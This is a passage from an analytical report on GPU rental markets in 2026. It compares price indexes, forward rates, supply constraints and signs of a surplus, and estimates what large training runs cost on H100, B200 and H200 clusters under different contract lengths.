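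Clusters that companies did build often opened late or waited for electricity. In November, CoreWeave had contracts for 4.6 gigawatts of power but only about 1.7 gigawatts in use (Sean, 2026, *CoreWeave's $132.5B backlog waits on 2.9 GW of power*). The remaining 2.9 gigawatts could run about 1.4 million GB300s, based on SemiAnalysis's ratio of about 24,000 per 50 megawatts. Together, those GB300s would have the arithmetic speed of about 3.2 million H100s.

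Old chips didn't come back to the market either. AI laboratories renewed their expiring H100 and H200 contracts, in some cases for another four years, so smaller customers could not bid for those clusters. SemiAnalysis adds that laboratories also signed some shorter contracts to cover their needs until their own large clusters opened. They therefore competed with start-ups for one- to three-year deals.

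Borrowing was another limit on supply, though the evidence doesn't show that it became harder in 2026. In a July article on GPU loans, SemiAnalysis says that lenders want an investment-grade customer behind each cluster, or a guarantee from an investment-grade company. Hyperscalers provide many of these guarantees, and SemiAnalysis warns that lending will stall once they have guaranteed as much as they can. A small neocloud that wants to rent to start-ups has neither kind of backing. This restricts who can build for start-ups, but lenders already worked this way, so it doesn't explain the sudden jump in rents in February.

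### Why the indexes disagree

In late November, the hourly rent for a B200 ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 across four indexes. On the standard assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore cost between $204 million and $275 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from which prices each index includes and how much weight it gives to each seller.

Ornn tracks prices in completed deals, while Silicon Data collects asking prices from cloud, broker and marketplace listings. EconoTimes reported that H100 deals in October averaged well below advertised rates. In November, however, Ornn's index for B200s was above Silicon Data's. Slow-moving list prices would explain both differences, since they stay too high when sellers are giving discounts and too low when customers are bidding up scarce chips.

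SemiAnalysis' composite reacts slowly partly because it leans toward hyperscalers, which seldom change their list prices, even when a chip is sold out. Its methodology also rejects implausibly large jumps, carries a provider's last price forward for a limited time when a new one is missing, and phases in results from the contract survey, which covers only the H100. These rules stop one faulty listing from moving the index, but they also hid most of the shortage. The H100 composite stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from January to March, while the midpoint of contract prices rose by about a third.

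An index's weights matter most when sellers charge very different amounts. In April, SemiAnalysis' B200 composite was $3.68 and Ornn's index reached $4.95. Tunguz found that the gap between the cheapest and most expensive B200 providers had widened greatly since September 2025. An index weighted toward either end can mislead a particular buyer even if it is accurate for its own sample.

None of the four gives the price of thousands of closely connected chips. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips from its AI data centres, said on 28 November that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters cost more, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He was defending SpaceX's prices a few days after reports that it had cut them, so his remark calls for some caution.

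### What forward prices missed

In April 2026, Silicon Data also launched a forward curve, which shows what today's contracts imply about future rents. CFA UK, a British association of investment professionals, explains the two rates behind it. The term rate is what a customer pays now to reserve a GPU for a set period. The forward rate is the rent for a later period that would make the term rates consistent. If a six-month term costs $2.00 an hour and a one-year term costs $1.80, the forward rate for the second six months is $1.60.

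Contract prices from November 2025 show how far off this method can be. Silicon Data's H100 index was then about $1.96, and the midpoint of SemiAnalysis' one-year contract range was about $1.73. If short-term rents had fallen in a straight line from $1.96 and averaged $1.73 over the year, they would have ended at about $1.49. The index actually ended the year at $3.08, about twice that.

That comparison somewhat overstates the market's pessimism, because it combines two samples and because customers get a discount for committing to a year. But even a forecast of no change would have been 36% too low.

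Later forecasts were also wrong. When Ornn's B200 index slipped in June from its peak of $6.11, traders on Kalshi, a site for betting on future events, doubted that it would reach a new high, according to TechNews 科技新報. The index had passed its earlier peak by early September.

Forward prices have since changed direction. In April, Silicon Data found that long contracts could cost more than on-demand rental because some companies would pay extra to be sure of having chips (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By late November, the 12-month rate for a B200 was $6.72, 7% less than the index price of $7.21. By the same straight-line reasoning, that implies a rent of about $6.23 in a year. Forward prices therefore seem to point to a modest fall, though their record gives little reason to rely on them.

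A newcomer can in principle protect itself against another rise in rents. CME, the American exchange operator, announced futures on H100 and B200 rents that would start trading on 5 October (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). A start-up that plans to train in six months could buy these futures now, and if rents rose, its gain on them would offset the higher rent. This works only to the extent that the start-up's own rent follows the index used for the futures, and a futures contract doesn't reserve any chips.

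### Signs of a surplus

On 24 November SemiAnalysis told clients it was starting to see "signs of a broader pricing cooldown", according to Parekh. Only a few weeks earlier, it had found rents still rising. Its main example of the cooldown was SpaceX, which had cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15.00–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid roughly that much, so small customers no longer paid a premium for scarce chips.

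Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX began offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23% below the $6.53 that Ornn reported for current deals. SpaceX probably expected H200 rents to fall, since it started with such a large discount.

SpaceX had its own reasons to cut prices first. It rents out most of its chips on short contracts, which either side can end on 90 days' notice, and it expects a large delivery of newer Nvidia chips in 2027. A provider with five-year contracts has much less need to cut. The many news stories about these cuts all rely on the same client note, so they count as one piece of evidence.

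Other evidence comes from brokers. The Information published *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* on 30 November and, three days later, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, which described start-ups quietly trying to pass on capacity. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the reporting that prices on some multi-year leases had dropped 30–40% within weeks and that server makers were cutting prices and delivery times to clear their stock. One of the start-ups, which was earning tens of millions of dollars a month, was reselling capacity because it had more chips than it needed between training runs.

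A new US rule may add to supply by barring Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres. According to Parekh, SemiAnalysis expects the rule to send more chips to the United States. Clusters already running in Southeast Asia could also take American customers, since developers can train models on chips in another country. No one has published an estimate of either effect.

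Demand looks less certain than it did in the spring. In April, SemiAnalysis argued that AI tools returned 5 to 10 times what they cost, so GPU rents could rise much further before customers cut back. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by November businesses were using more AI, but their spending on it had slowed sharply because the price per token had fallen. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business-payments company Ramp, said the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most.

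By Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% from late August to late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A company facing both changes would need nearly three times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep rent at the same share of revenue. Better software and smaller models can provide some of that gain, but AI companies cannot absorb rising rents and falling prices indefinitely.

However, SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn published data in early December showing fairly steady rents, as TechCrunch noted in an article that Faisal cites. Although Anthropic returned the H200s, it had taken over other capacity that SpaceX's AI unit had bought. The index firms' figures come mostly from neoclouds, though, so they could fail to reflect a change among the hyperscalers, which account for most of the demand.

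The brokers' reports and the indexes conflict less than they seem to. Brokers reported the steepest cuts on multi-year leases, whose prices depend on what people expect in 2028, while the indexes mainly follow short-term rents. Rents for some chips had clearly passed their peak. By 23 November, Ornn's H200 index was 16% below its high of 11 November, and its B300 index was 24% below its high of mid-October. But the B200 was still 34% more expensive than in early September. So far this looks like the end of a very steep rise rather than a general surplus, which would need much more new supply.

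That supply may well arrive in 2027. JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to grow to 23.3 million, and CoreWeave's missing 2.9 gigawatts should gradually come into use. In 2024 rents fell when many delayed clusters opened at about the same time. They could fall again when the delays that pushed them up in early 2026 end, especially if start-ups are already reselling GPU time they don't need.

### The two runs at current prices

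The same formula works for the B200 if we change the chip speed. The B200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in dense 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization it completes 3.24 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, compared with 1.42 × 10^18 for an H100. At that rate, a GPT-4-scale run takes 6.5 million B200-hours, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 30.9 million.

| Chip and kind of price | Date | Price per GPU-hour | GPT-4-scale run | 10^26 run |
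|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, midpoint | October 2025 | $1.70 | $25 million | $119 million |
| H100, one-year contract, midpoint | April 2026 | $2.40 | $35 million | $169 million |
| H100, Silicon Data's index | Late November 2026 | $3.08 | $45 million | $216 million |
| B200, Silicon Data's index | Late November 2026 | $7.21 | $47 million | $223 million |
| B200, 12-month rate | Late November 2026 | $6.72 | $44 million | $207 million |

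The first and third rows use different kinds of price, so comparing them exaggerates the rise. Silicon Data's index rose from about $1.96 to $3.08 over the year to late November. By that index, the cost of a GPT-4-scale run rose by about $16 million and the cost of a 10^26 run by nearly $80 million.

At the November index prices, 10^18 FLOP cost $2.16 on an H100 and $2.23 on a B200. This 3% difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either price, so renters were evidently paying about the same for computation on either chip.

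The costs are this close only if both chips reach the same utilization. Meta averaged 35% on its H100s, which would make the 10^26 run cost $247 million. Reflection AI averaged 18% on GB300s, and at that utilization the run would cost $494 million on B200s. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the B200, because developers have had less time to tune their software for Blackwell and Reflection AI was training a mixture-of-experts model. Still, a newcomer that can't expect to match its H100 utilization on B200s would do better with H100s. SemiAnalysis found in April that H100s could still offer the best value for training, which helped keep them in demand.

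### The terms a newcomer faces

Newer chips make the cluster smaller. A 10^26 run in 90 days takes about 14,300 B200s instead of 32,500 H100s, and a GPT-4-scale run takes 3,000 instead of 6,800. A smaller cluster also has fewer connections between chips and fewer parts that can fail, though Blackwell systems have had their own reliability problems.

A year's contract is harder to afford than it was at the 2025 low. Renting 14,300 B200s for a year at $6.72 an hour each costs about $840 million, compared with $484 million for the equivalent H100 cluster in October 2025. If the provider asks for the usual 25% in advance, the newcomer has to pay $210 million before training starts, slightly more than the run itself costs at that rate. For a GPT-4-scale run, the year's contract costs about $177 million and the prepayment is $44 million.

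GPUs now cost far more per hour on shorter contracts. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what cloud companies earn per megawatt of AI capacity each year under contracts of different lengths. The last column converts those figures to an hourly price per GPU, using SemiAnalysis' ratio of 480 GB300s per megawatt.

| Commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year | Rough price per GB300-hour |
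|---|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | About $40 million | $9.50 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period (SpaceX, estimated by HSBC) | $22–50 million | $5.20–11.90 |
| Three years (the neocloud IREN) | Over $20 million | Over $4.80 |
| Five years (several contracts) | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.40 |

The conversion is approximate, because companies count megawatts in different ways and don't all rent out GB300s. Some of the gap may also be due to the contracts being signed at different times. But customers who commit for only a few months seem to pay about twice the three-year rate and at least twice the five-year rate. When San Francisco Compute rented out H100s by the month, it charged 20% more than the rate for a one-year contract.

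Even so, a short contract is usually cheapest for a newcomer with a single model to train. If a GB300 does the same work as a B200, a 10^26 run on a short contract at $9.50 per chip-hour costs about $293 million. A three-year contract for the same 14,300 chips at $4.80 would cost $1.8 billion, and the run would use only a twelfth of the contract period.

SpaceX's rent cuts help most with the smaller run. At its new price of $10–12 an hour per chip, a GPT-4-scale run costs $65–78 million on chips as fast as a B200, compared with almost $100 million before the cut. Completing that run in 90 days takes 3,000 chips, which is well under Musk's 5,000-chip threshold, below which prices are falling, while a 10^26 run needs 14,300.

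A newcomer could stay below 5,000 B200s by training for longer. A 10^26 run would take about 257 days on exactly 5,000. On 3,550, it would take about 362 days, nearly the full length of a one-year contract, and cost about $209 million in total. The prepayment would be about $52 million instead of $210 million, but the model would come out nine months later.

The H200s that Anthropic returned are a rare chance to rent a very large existing cluster. At $5 an hour and 40% utilization, a 10^26 FLOP training run on them would cost about $351 million, and all 50,000 could finish it in 59 days. The price is over 60% higher than on H100s at the index rate, because the rent includes extra memory that a training run needs less. If SpaceX applies its usual terms and can end the contract on 90 days' notice, a newcomer planning a 90-day run would have almost no margin for failed starts or delays.
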